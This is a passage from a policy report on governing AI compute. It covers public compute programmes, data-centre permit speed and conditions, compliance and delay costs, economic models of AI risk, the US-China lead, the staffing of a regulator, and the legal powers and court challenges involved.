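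Most of the programme's chips were idle. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted 15,114 chips in use and just over 300 users. Citing press reports, veda.ng gives a lower count of 7,418 chips running, out of 12,638 that the programme had assigned and 33,099 that providers had committed. Takshashila's figure may therefore include reserved chips that were not switched on.

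Low demand is only part of the explanation. Researchers need a record of cited publications to qualify, and a committee reviews any request above 5,000 chip-hours. Users still pay much of the cost. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) quotes a consultant who says leases end after seven days, which is a serious risk for anyone in the middle of a training run. Takshashila proposes replacing the portal with vouchers that users could spend at any cloud company that meets common technical standards. Vouchers would remove some of the delay, but officials would still have to decide who should get them.

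In the United States the problem is the reverse. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the Genesis Mission received more than 5,000 proposals and has started 297 projects, so about one in seventeen succeeded. That rate overstates the shortage of chips, because applicants were also competing for research grants. Most of the first awards went to small teams. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), the Energy Department added $159 million in October for 12 larger projects, on subjects from fusion to rare-earth metals. It is too early to judge their results.

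The clearest products so far come from India. Sarvam AI reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, with the government covering 40% of the bill, or about $11 million. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Sarvam and three other teams launched models this year that beat leading ones on some tests in Indian languages, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. In Britain, DSIT credits Isambard-AI with helping a small company build tools for diagnosing lung cancer and planning radiotherapy.

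None of this proves that the programmes caused the work, since a strong team might have found chips elsewhere. When Britain allocates compute to start-ups, it picks some of the middling applications partly at random, according to StartupMag. Officials could compare the winners and losers among them a few years later to see whether the free compute made a difference.

### What a faster permit is worth

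Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. They changed one assumption at a time to see how much value an American site would lose.

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at double the price | $441 million |
| No state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
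| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

On these figures, a state could abolish its tax breaks without leaving the developer worse off if it got the site open seven months sooner. The authors call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data secret. The cost of delay would also fall if a glut of chips lowered rental prices.

A data centre takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United States, compared with 42 in Germany. A permit office can shorten that only where paperwork causes the delay. Where projects are waiting for a grid connection or a transformer, it helps more to remove speculative projects from the queue, or to connect sites early if they agree to use less power at peak times. The US government can also offer federal land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites,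 some of which already have heavy power lines, to host data centres. Builders there still have to wait for electricity and usually an environmental review.

If reforms let every American data centre open six months sooner, and there were enough chips to fill them, the country would have about 1.7 times as much computing power at any given date, with capacity tripling every year. If methods also improved threefold a year, that would be worth about three months of AI progress. This would be a one-time gain, and progress would then continue at its old pace from a higher level.

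### Chip factories and guaranteed purchases

If chips are the bottleneck, faster permits will mostly change where the chips go, and only more factories can raise the total. In 2022 Congress set aside $39 billion for chip factories, but they are slow to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Some of the plant's output may also replace chips TSMC would otherwise have made in Taiwan. The subsidies are therefore more useful as insurance against a war or blockade than as a way to speed up AI this decade.

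Under a guaranteed purchase, the government pays nothing until the supplier delivers. The EU and its member states will buy computing time from the gigafactories, using up to €10 billion of public money, and expect this to attract another €20 billion from investors. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls the public buyer an "anchor customer". A builder that already has a customer can get a loan more easily. Britain has similarly promised to spend £150 million of its new supercomputer's budget on new kinds of inference chip, which could help start-ups that have a design but no customers. In both cases, the government may pay for outdated technology if it fixes the specification too early.

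### Compute and permits with conditions

Governments can attach conditions to faster permits. If a permit that arrives a year early is worth $550 million to a developer, the developer should accept conditions that cost less than that. A state could require $200 million towards new power lines and $100 million of extra security, and the developer would still gain $250 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest fast-track reviews for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. Conditions could also include protecting model weights, keeping an accurate register of chips, or installing meters that let inspectors check how a cluster is used. This approach works only while the ordinary process is slow, so it gives officials a reason not to speed that process up.

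In January 2025, President Biden issued an order offering developers federal land for data centres if they paid the full cost of building and powering them, met security standards and assessed the national security risks of models they developed there. President Trump revoked it that July and issued a new order that still offers land and faster permits, but without most of those conditions.

Conditions on public compute can steer research towards certain subjects. The first call for NAIRR projects favoured safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to the NAIRR Pilot, but FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that the projects ranged from the safety of language models to agricultural pests. A government could also give hospitals and water companies free use of models that find flaws in their software, so that they can fix the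 flaws before attackers exploit them. Takshashila wants anyone who receives a voucher to publish the resulting models and data. That is a fair condition for public money in most fields, but a poor one when the model could help someone design a virus.

These conditions influence only those who need the help. A university may change its research plans to get 300 free chips, while OpenAI has no reason to. To influence the leading developers, a government has to offer something they cannot easily buy, such as an earlier grid connection.

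### Speeding up some AI work while slowing the rest

A uniform slowdown would delay new medicines and better cyber defences along with dangerous systems. A government could instead steer AI development by capping the largest training runs while supporting work it wants sooner. It might give safety and medical researchers free compute and let data centres that accept monitoring skip the permit queue. These measures could complement rules that make companies move their own compute towards customers and safety research. But the work a government wants to speed up uses the same chips and many of the same methods as the work it wants to slow.

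Keeping chips for separate uses is the easier part, at least on public machines, because the operator knows who is using them and can cut off a project that departs from its stated purpose. On a private cluster, officials would face the difficulties of telling training from inference.

Money for safety research can more easily end up funding other work. If a company already planned to spend $10 million on safety research and the government pays for it instead, the company can spend its $10 million on something else. Funding universities and independent groups avoids most of this problem, since few of them are also building leading models. If the government does fund companies, it could require them not to cut their own safety spending.

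Methods are the hardest to contain. The White House describes one Genesis project as using AI to design more efficient chips "for both AI computing and national security". Another, led by Fermilab, aims to cut the time needed for parts of chip design from months to minutes. Both projects count as AI for science, but they could also speed up AI itself if they succeed.

Public grants are also large enough to produce new training methods. The UK government's *AI open access call* offers up to 1.4 million chip-hours per project, or about 320 chips running for six months. Those chips could perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice what Barnett's trend implies for a typical training innovation in 2028. If a project published an improvement, anyone could use it, including the companies under the cap.

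Public compute would probably add little to the total that advances general AI. Suppose a cap cuts the leading developers' research compute from 100 units to 50, and the government gives outside researchers another 5. If a third of the outside work also improved general AI, the total would rise from 50 to about 52. But an important idea can take very little compute to find, as the Transformer did, and another discovery like it could undo much of the cap's effect. A government that wanted to slow AI would therefore do better to support work on tumour data or pathogen detection than on chip design or cheaper training.

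A second problem with steering is that beneficial work may depend on the leading models. The Genesis platform gives scientists access to these models through a common gateway, as FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes, and companies have pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. A cap that delayed the next generation of models would also delay those scientists' work. Defenders of computer networks may also need models as good as the attackers'. Steering works best where specialised or existing models are enough. Where they are not, the government has to choose between speeding up beneficial work and delaying the leading models.

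Public compute can also work against a government's other AI policies. In February the European Commission launched a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). That may make sense for a region that wants to depend less on American companies, but it would fit poorly with a cap on frontier training.

### Who pays, and does it feed a race?

Critics say data centre subsidies reward companies for building what they would have built anyway, and the figures largely support them. State tax breaks are worth about 3% of a site's lifetime value, and chips, which cost much the same everywhere, make up most of the investment. When every state offers the same break, the breaks don't change where companies build, and the states lose the revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want democracies to build more, still advise against spending public money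 on such a profitable industry. The objection applies much less to free compute for academics, because few of them could rent thousands of chips themselves.

Faster permits can also raise other customers' bills, because utilities spread the cost of new lines and power plants among all their customers. Developers can afford to cover these costs themselves. In the model, electricity takes less than 5% of an American site's revenue, and opening a year earlier is worth more than a doubling of the power price would cost. However, spending more cannot quickly increase the supply of equipment such as transformers. While that equipment is scarce, households may pay more even if the developer covers every cost that regulators can trace to it. Permits should therefore favour sites that bring their own power or can cut their use at peak times.

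A harder objection to answer is that if each country speeds up its permits to stay ahead of the others, all of them may reach dangerous systems sooner, in the same order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want democracies to gain ground on authoritarian states without speeding up AI overall. That is possible if the supply of chips is fixed, since a chip installed in Ohio cannot also go to the Gulf. But a Wall Street analyst told them that "power rules everything right now", and if electricity is the bottleneck, faster grid connections will put more chips to work worldwide. A government worried about the race could still offer faster permits only to sites that accept a limit on frontier training.

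## What the regimes would cost and what they would buy

Rules on computing power can hurt a country in four ways. Companies pay for compliance, meaning paperwork, tests and security. Delay leaves expensive chips and engineers idle. The public loses output when useful AI arrives later, and the country may lose ground to rivals that do not slow down. In return, a government hopes for fewer or smaller accidents, more time for safety research and for society to adapt, and the ability to act later if AI proves more dangerous than expected. Compliance is the only one of these effects with anything like an official cost estimate.

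### Compliance

In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, Rinehart divides the Bureau of Industry and Security's estimate of the hours needed to comply with its proposed 2024 reporting rule among 15 companies. Each would spend 333 hours a year, or about $52,000 at $157 an hour. Three trade groups told the agency that its estimate was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Official estimates of paperwork have been far too low before. Congress's auditors reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million.

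New York's RAISE Act has no official estimate of this kind. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read the bill and guess how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and these were based on a stricter draft, which would have required regular outside audits and fined companies 5% to 15% of their compute costs. The amended law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

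The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what it would cost to comply with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it estimates €362,500 for five extra staff to test the model for three months, €101,162 for an outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, a total of about €0.8 million. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, longer tests and a more expensive evaluation raise the total to about €1.4 million. The table compares these figures with the cost of renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run, which might be $390 million.

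| Rule | Who made the estimate | Cost per company or model | Share of $390 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reports, as proposed in 2024 | Bureau of Industry and Security | $52,000 a year | 0.01% |
| The same reports | Peko Wan | Up to $815,500 a year | 0.2% |
| New York's draft of June 2025 | Chatbots, for Rinehart | $168,000 to $441,000 in the first year | 0.04% to 0.1% |
| The European Parliament's draft of 2023 | The Future Society | €1.4 million per model | 0.4% |

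Even if every estimate were ten times too low, the paperwork and tests would add at most about 4% to the cost of a run this size. They would add proportionally more for smaller models. The Future Society reports that compliance would cost 1.34% of the investment in a 10^24 model, but it counts the full price of buying the chips in that investment. It argues that developers of leading models had to buy because cloud companies could not supply large enough clusters. But a developer can use the same chips for its next model. At $5.60 per chip-hour, renting enough chips for a 10^24 run would cost about $3.9 million, and compliance would add more than a fifth to that. The Future Society used its low percentages to argue for stricter rules on models of this size, but that argument looks much weaker when costs are calculated on a rental basis.

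Critics of the EU's AI Act often cite higher figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates of up to €400,000 per system and 17% of development costs. The percentage does not apply to frontier models, because the estimates cover AI systems in general, most of which cost far less to build.

Tougher licence duties, such as protection against the most capable foreign spies, could cost much more than any figure in the table. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a RAND estimate that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $277 million to $345 million, around 200 times The Future Society's estimate for a 10^26 model. RAND also warns that overly strict security requirements could hold back innovation and shut out small firms. A government could reasonably decide that protection from theft is worth the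 money, but it should acknowledge that the cost goes far beyond paperwork.

### Thirty idle days

Suppose a regulator's decision leaves 100,000 chips idle for 30 days, and each chip would otherwise rent for $2 an hour:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days × $2 = $144 million.

The cost depends as much on the price per chip-hour as on the number of idle days. The same month would cost $130 million at the $1.80 that Heim and Koessler assumed, or $403 million at the $5.60 that Sastry and colleagues assumed. The $2 price is therefore near the bottom of the range, and newer chips generally rent for more. The idle month uses up 72 million chip-hours, about as many as H100s need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

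The $144 million leaves out the salaries of engineers who are waiting, the profit lost when a product launches late, and whatever the public would have gained from having it sooner. A company also loses more if it waits alone than if its competitors wait too, since customers who switch to a competitor may not come back.

The figure can also be too high, because chips can still be used for other work during a ban on training. If the company could rent them to someone else, or use them to serve customers, at 80% of the normal price, the month would cost it only $29 million. This is the main economic argument for making companies move compute to customers instead of switching it off. The argument is weaker if every developer does so at once, because the extra supply would push prices down.

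### What the public loses and gains by waiting

Lost output could easily exceed the cost of idle chips. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If a new generation of models raised that by half a percent, a 30-day delay would cost about $12 billion, or more than 80 times the rental bill. The half-percent figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much the next generation will add.

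Slowing research doesn't have to reduce people's use of AI today. Fist and colleagues report that the leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. Shifting some of that power to customers would let more people use existing models now, but would delay better ones. A freeze on data centres, by contrast, holds back both research and ordinary use.

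The clearest benefit would be preventing an accident. A delay that costs $144 million is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by at least 1.4 percentage points, or of a $100 billion accident by 0.14 points. If the delay also costs $12 billion in lost output, it would have to cut the chance of the $100 billion accident by about 12 points, and few safety tests could guarantee a reduction that large. Short delays to models with a specific, testable danger are therefore much easier to justify on these terms than a general slowdown. Only a threat far larger than $100 billion would justify a general slowdown, and its supporters usually have human extinction in mind.

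Slowing AI is useful only if people use the extra time. In August, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. Holding back Mythos could therefore give defenders only a few months to repair their software. Biological defences may need more time. Fist and colleagues argue that attackers mostly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and equipment, which take years to build. A slower pace would help there, provided that governments paid for the defences in the meantime. The group's proposed early-warning system for new pathogens would cost $80 million a year, less than the cost of the idle month in the example.

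AI Futures Project calculates that most of the delay from a constant limit on the share of compute used for research would come while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when the dangers are greater and more capable models could help with safety research.

Monitoring would give governments the option to act later. Suppose 15 companies each spend $1 million a year on reports. That $15 million would be worth spending if it gave the government at least a 0.15% chance each year of preventing a $10 billion accident that would otherwise have happened. Fist and colleagues also see a political benefit. They argue that officials caught unprepared by a serious incident might rush into a much more expensive policy, such as the proposed ban on new data centres.

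### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

Economists have tried to work out when the benefits of AI justify a risk to everyone's lives. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines a single planner who decides how long society should use a technology that makes people richer but might kill them all. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption by a rate g each year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. The planner chooses the number of years, T, that makes this as large as possible:

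e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance that humanity survives for T years. The second is how well off people are by then, where c₀ is today's consumption and u converts consumption into wellbeing. The planner should stop when

g = δ × v(c), with v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)).

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. The condition compares an extra year's growth with the extra risk of losing everything.

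Assuming growth of 10% a year, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a starting v of 6, Jones finds that the planner should continue until v reaches 10. That takes 40 years if wellbeing follows the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Over those 40 years, consumption rises about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 33%. SIEPR's *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* quotes Jones as finding it surprising that people with such preferences would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

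The result depends heavily on the shape of u. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the value of extra consumption falls faster and wellbeing has an upper limit. On the same numbers, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is about 4%. Jones finds that the planner should remain cautious even if AI brings unlimited wealth, as long as wellbeing has such a limit. With a starting v of 6, unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. The case for caution is weaker if AI also helps people live much longer, because the planner is then weighing the lives at risk against longer lives as well as extra consumption.

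The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2% rather than 1%, the stopping point is a v of 5, which is below the starting value, so even the bold planner should not begin. No one can measure the risk accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%.

The condition also gives a rough test for a slowdown. If v is 6, cutting the yearly extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth giving up 0.6 points of growth. People who disagree about pausing AI may differ only on the value of δ in this calculation.

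In Jones's model, the planner has no foreign rivals and waiting does not make the technology safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the choice to pause before using AI. Its author published a correction in August 2025 after finding a coding error, and the corrected results favour a pause in some cases. The correction is a reason to be suspicious of any "optimal" pause length from such a model.

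### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), ask how quickly society should adopt a technology whose dangers it is still learning about. Their model divides the economy into sectors. The new technology is more productive than the old one, but it might cause a disaster, and some sectors may be unable to switch back afterwards. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the technology when

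B > μ × λ × D,

where B is the yearly gain, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and D is the damage. Each year without a disaster makes danger less likely, so μ falls and more sectors can safely join.

Suppose μ starts at 20% and λ is also 20%. Sectors where a disaster would cost less than 25 times the yearly gain should adopt at once. A sector where it would cost 40 times the gain should wait until μ falls to 12.5%, which would take nearly three years without a disaster. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where mistakes would do the least damage. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. Companies that do not pay for the damage will adopt too soon, and a rule that treats every sector alike will not usually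 correct this.

The argument for waiting depends on society learning in the meantime. If people can discover the dangers only by using an AI system, they would learn little during a long ban, and small trials are better. The model also concerns how people use AI, so it supports separate rules for hospitals, power grids and customer service more directly than it supports a cap on training. A cap would fit the argument only if the disaster could happen inside the developer's data centre, before any sector had chosen whether to use the system.

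### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The most common strategic objection is that American rules would slow only American companies, letting Chinese developers overtake them and gain the economic and military advantages of better AI. The US lead is only several months, and China could expand its computing capacity quickly if it had the chips. Fist and colleagues note that China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States last year and added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. Chinese companies have also found ways around American controls. Fist and colleagues describe Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as the best Chinese model in August, and the White House says the company trained it on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand.

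Supporters of a slowdown reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they distil American models and copy American methods. AI Futures Project accordingly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted American industry. Fist and colleagues cite an American industry estimate that stopping such distillation would add about seven months to the American lead. Both figures are untested judgements, and American AI companies have an interest in emphasising how much their rivals copy. DeepSeek's own inventions show that Chinese researchers would still make progress.

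A country can also choose to slow down and use up its lead. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last under two assumptions. In one, China continues at full speed whatever the United States does. In the other, a complete American halt would cut Chinese progress to half speed, and a partial slowdown would reduce it in proportion.

| American speed | Lead lasts, if China keeps full speed | Lead lasts, if China slows too |
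|---|---|---|
| 75% of normal | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% of normal | 12 months | 24 months |
| Complete halt | 6 months | 12 months |

In each column, every slowdown delays American AI by the same total before the lead runs out: six months if China keeps full speed and twelve if it slows. A gentler slowdown spreads that delay over a longer period. The United States can therefore choose when to use its spare months, so AI Futures Project's preference for saving them matters. The table assumes that American companies could return to full speed immediately and that officials would notice in time that the lead was disappearing.

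Chip controls could lengthen the lead. According to Fist and colleagues, the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American developers have only about 10 times as much to use. The difference comes from approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and rented chips. Closing these channels and tightening controls on chipmaking machines could raise the advantage well above 100 times, which they expect would add several months to the lead. In the best case, with distillation stopped as well, they think the lead could exceed two years.

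That total is plausible but optimistic. The present lead of about eight months and the seven gained by stopping distillation make 15, so chip controls would have to add at least another nine. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, widening the compute gap from 10 times to 100 times would add about ten months. But the new controls would not remove chips that Chinese companies already have, and their full effect would take years. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips may not survive in court. The production figures are the strongest evidence in this part of the debate. The estimates in months are weaker because, like every other forecast, they depend on an uncertain link between compute and progress.

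Fist and Khan published a shorter version of their argument on the economist Noah Smith's blog. One of their readers objected that extending the American lead conflicts with the aim of moving companies away from ever more capable models. The two aims do conflict if the lead comes from faster research at home, but much less if it comes from restricting China's supply of chips.

The risk of theft weakens the case for racing. AI Futures Project and Fist and colleagues agree that AI companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models. If a company races to build a very powerful model, China may steal it and have it at the same time. AI Futures Project suggests that slowing research while improving security could give the United States a larger lead at the stage that matters most. No one has evidence of how quickly companies could reach that level of security, and the argument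 fails if they use the extra months for something else.

### Who gains market power

Compliance costs are largely the same for every company, so they burden small ones most. At The Future Society's prices, a model with a hundred times the compute costs only 1.7 times as much to approve. Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation warned in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule for Reporting Requirements* (2024) that compute thresholds could also burden open-source projects, which may have no sales revenue to pay for lawyers.

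Legislators have mostly dealt with this by exempting small developers, and New York also exempts universities doing academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how rules can still favour large companies. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the draft's toughest requirements mostly feasible for big companies. A developer that has shown its best model to be safe can also rely on similar safeguards for its weaker models, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. This saves a good deal of work for a company with several models but doesn't help a newcomer that has only one.

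Limits on supply concentrate the market more than paperwork requirements do, because newcomers can no longer compete for new capacity and have to outbid companies that already hold chips.

If a cap set the same absolute compute limit for every company, smaller developers could catch up with larger ones until they reached it. A limit set as a percentage of each company's compute would preserve the existing gaps.

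Rules that delay only releases may concentrate a different kind of power. Fist and Khan note that companies already seem to use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public gets them. A long release review would extend that period unless the regulator also restricted internal use.

| Regime | Main cost | Main benefit | Who bears the cost | Can the government reverse it? | Market concentration |
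|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Paperwork and some loss of privacy | Better evidence and the option to act later | Developers, chipmakers and cloud companies | Easily, though it cannot undo a leak | Little change if small firms are exempt |
| Licensing | Delays and possibly expensive security | Stops some dangerous training runs or releases | Applicants, and customers who wait | Yes, but a rejected product may have lost its market | Rises, especially if approval is slow or secret |
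| Caps on training or research | Better AI arrives later, and the lead over China may shrink | Time for safety research and adaptation | Leading developers and future users | Quickly, but stored-up chips could cause a sudden jump | Falls under equal absolute limits, little change under percentage limits |
| Data centre moratoria | Less computing for every purpose | Slows growth without inspecting how companies use chips | Builders, newcomers and customers | Slowly, because construction takes about two years | Rises sharply |
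| Subsidies and faster permits | Public money, and perhaps a faster race | Research outside the big companies, and leverage to set conditions | Taxpayers and some electricity customers | Payments can stop, but the data centres remain | Falls with public compute, rises if permits mainly help large builders |

Repealing a rule does not always undo its effects. A start-up that closes during a two-year freeze will not reopen when the freeze ends, and its engineers will probably have joined one of the companies that already had chips.

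## What each regime would demand of government

Estimates of the cost of rules on computing power mostly count companies' time and money. A government would also have to hire people who can apply the rules, give them legal powers and make sure they decide on a training run before it ends. Some of this is ordinary administration, but judging whether an advanced model is safe takes skills that are scarce outside the companies that build such models.

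### Six jobs and the people to do them

The staff numbers below are illustrative and cover only the people doing the work itself.

| Job | Skills | Legal power | Secure facilities | Speed needed | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a chip registry | Databases, auditing | Compulsory reports of sales and transfers | A well-protected database | Days | 12 |
| Inspect data centres | Chip and network engineering | Entry to private sites | Storage for company records | A day's notice or less | 145 |
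| Judge safety cases | Machine learning, hacking, biology | Access to models, power to refuse | A classified test laboratory | About 60 days | 33 to 98 |
| Set and revise a cap | Forecasting, economics | Power to change the number without a new law | Storage for company data | At least once a year | 15 |
| Grant compute | Scientific review, grant management | Money from Congress | None for most projects | Weeks | 34 |
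| Punish breaches | Investigation, litigation | Subpoenas, orders to stop, fines | Storage for evidence | Hours to halt a run | 60 |

A registry is the easiest regime for a government to run. If it covered five million chips, and one entry in a thousand took an official half a day to sort out each year, the work would take 2,500 days a year, or about 12 people. The work is more like vehicle licensing than AI research, although spies would want this database much more than a vehicle register.

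Inspection takes the most people. If four inspectors visit each of 200 large data centres four times a year, and each visit takes two weeks including the report, the government needs about 145 inspectors. Remote checks could reduce that number. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about what the chip is computing. But Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that no AI verification technology is mature, and they estimate that even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on it. A government that wanted 20 of these specialists would have to hire two-fifths of them.

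Reviewing safety cases needs the scarcest skills. If ten companies each plan two very large runs a year, and eight examiners spend nine weeks on each case, the work would keep 33 people busy. But five applications in the same month would need 40, so an agency staffed for the average would miss its deadlines. Projections imply nearly 60 new models above 10^26 FLOP a year by the end of the decade, which would take 98 examiners. The government could pay outside assessors to do some of this work, but it would still need people who could judge the quality of their assessments.

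Revising a cap takes few people, but the legal process has to be fast. If methods improve threefold a year, a cap that takes 18 months to revise will be about five times too loose by the time the revision takes effect. The Commerce Department proposed its know-your-customer rule for cloud companies in January 2024 and still has not finished it. Congress could avoid such delays by writing a formula for updating the cap into the law, or by letting the agency change the number first and defend it afterwards.

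Granting compute mostly takes reviewers' time. If three scientists each spent half a day on every one of the Genesis Mission's roughly 5,000 proposals, the work would occupy 34 people for a year, though agencies usually borrow reviewers from universities.

Enforcement requires someone on call with the authority to stop a training run, because an official who takes a month to act on a 100-day run lets nearly a third of it finish. Fines and prosecutions can follow over months or years. The table's figure of 60 enforcement staff is a guess, as is the figure of 15 for the cap.

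These jobs would take roughly 300 to 360 people. If each needs one colleague in management, law, security or computing, the total is 600 to 730. At $350,000 per employee, close to what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends, the agency would cost $210 million to $255 million a year. That is less than the $390 million a developer might pay to rent chips for one run of 10^26 FLOP, so recruitment is likely to be harder than funding.

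### How existing agencies compare

The figures here are approximate and mostly date from 2025 or early 2026. Several American agencies have lost staff since President Trump began cutting the federal workforce.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Closest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | 550 to 600 | $235 million | Chip registry, enforcement |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 2,800 | $950 million | Inspection, safety cases |
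| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), aircraft certification | 1,300 to 1,500 | $300 million | Safety cases |
| EU AI Office | 125 | €46.5 million to set it up | Supervising general-purpose models |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million | Testing models |

BIS already knows the chip trade and has investigators who can build criminal cases. But its licensing officers mainly ask who is buying a product and what for, and don't have to predict how it will behave. BIS also deals with thousands of exporters of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts, so only a fraction of its staff work on AI chips.

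The NRC has about 30 employees for each operating reactor. At that ratio, 200 data centres would need 6,000 people, which is surely too many, because a data centre cannot melt down and many NRC staff oversee hospitals and factories that use radioactive material. Reactors change slowly, so an inspector's knowledge stays useful far longer than it would in AI. Two of the NRC's practices would transfer well. It keeps inspectors stationed at every nuclear plant and rotates them after some years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. It also recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, which protects it from some fights over funding.

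The FAA certifies aircraft with a fairly small staff because it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking for it. An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to do the same, but this can be dangerous. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA had delegated too much and understood too little about the flight-control software involved. The FAA's approach also doesn't carry over to AI because aircraft engineers have detailed standards to test against, while AI developers have few.

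The two European bodies are closer in subject but do narrower jobs. The EU AI Office can demand information and, since August 2026, fine developers of general-purpose models, but many of its staff work on research funding and industrial policy instead. The British institute has built one of the strongest government testing teams for about £66 million a year. It has no power to demand a model or block a release, so it depends on developers' cooperation. Its budget is a guide to the cost of good testing, but gives little indication of the cost of inspectors, lawyers and appeals.

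### Powers the government already has

The Defense Production Act, which BIS used for its 2024 survey of developers, is the quickest way to get information. A new survey of chip owners would record who held chips at one point in time, but it wouldn't create a permanent registry, since most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. The penalty for refusing to answer is also dated, a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The act also lets the president direct scarce materials towards national defence. An administration could try to use this power to ration chips, but a company would argue that Congress meant it to increase production, not to hold an industry back.

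Export controls can stop transactions, including some within the United States. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country counts as an export, which helps to explain how the Commerce Department could make Anthropic withdraw its models in June. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign citizens, so the department could slow a developer by requiring licences for its foreign staff. That would penalise companies for employing foreigners, regardless of how risky their work is. Export controls give the government no clear way to stop an American company with American staff from training a model on chips it owns in the United States.

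Emergency economic powers are weaker at home. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. He could use it against a foreign investor or a foreign cloud customer. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices would also resist its use to cap domestic computing.

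Providing free computer time would require only funding, because the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department can already award it. A permanent domestic registry, routine inspections, a licence for training or release, a compute cap and a national freeze on data centres would all need a statute, or at least have a very weak legal basis without one.

### How companies could fight back in court

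If the government imposed a cap without a new statute, a company's best argument against it would be that Congress never authorised it. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Export controls are unusually hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review, but a company can still argue that Commerce has exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

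A clear statute would settle the question of authority but leave others open:

- Inspections: the Constitution usually requires a warrant or a chance to object before officials search a business. The Supreme Court has recognised few exceptions for closely regulated industries, and AI is not yet among them. Congress could provide for quick warrants.
- Free speech: courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. A limit on the number of operations has a better chance than a ban on publishing research or model weights, because it doesn't depend on what anyone says.
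- Trade secrets: if officials promised confidentiality and then disclosed a company's methods, the government might owe compensation.
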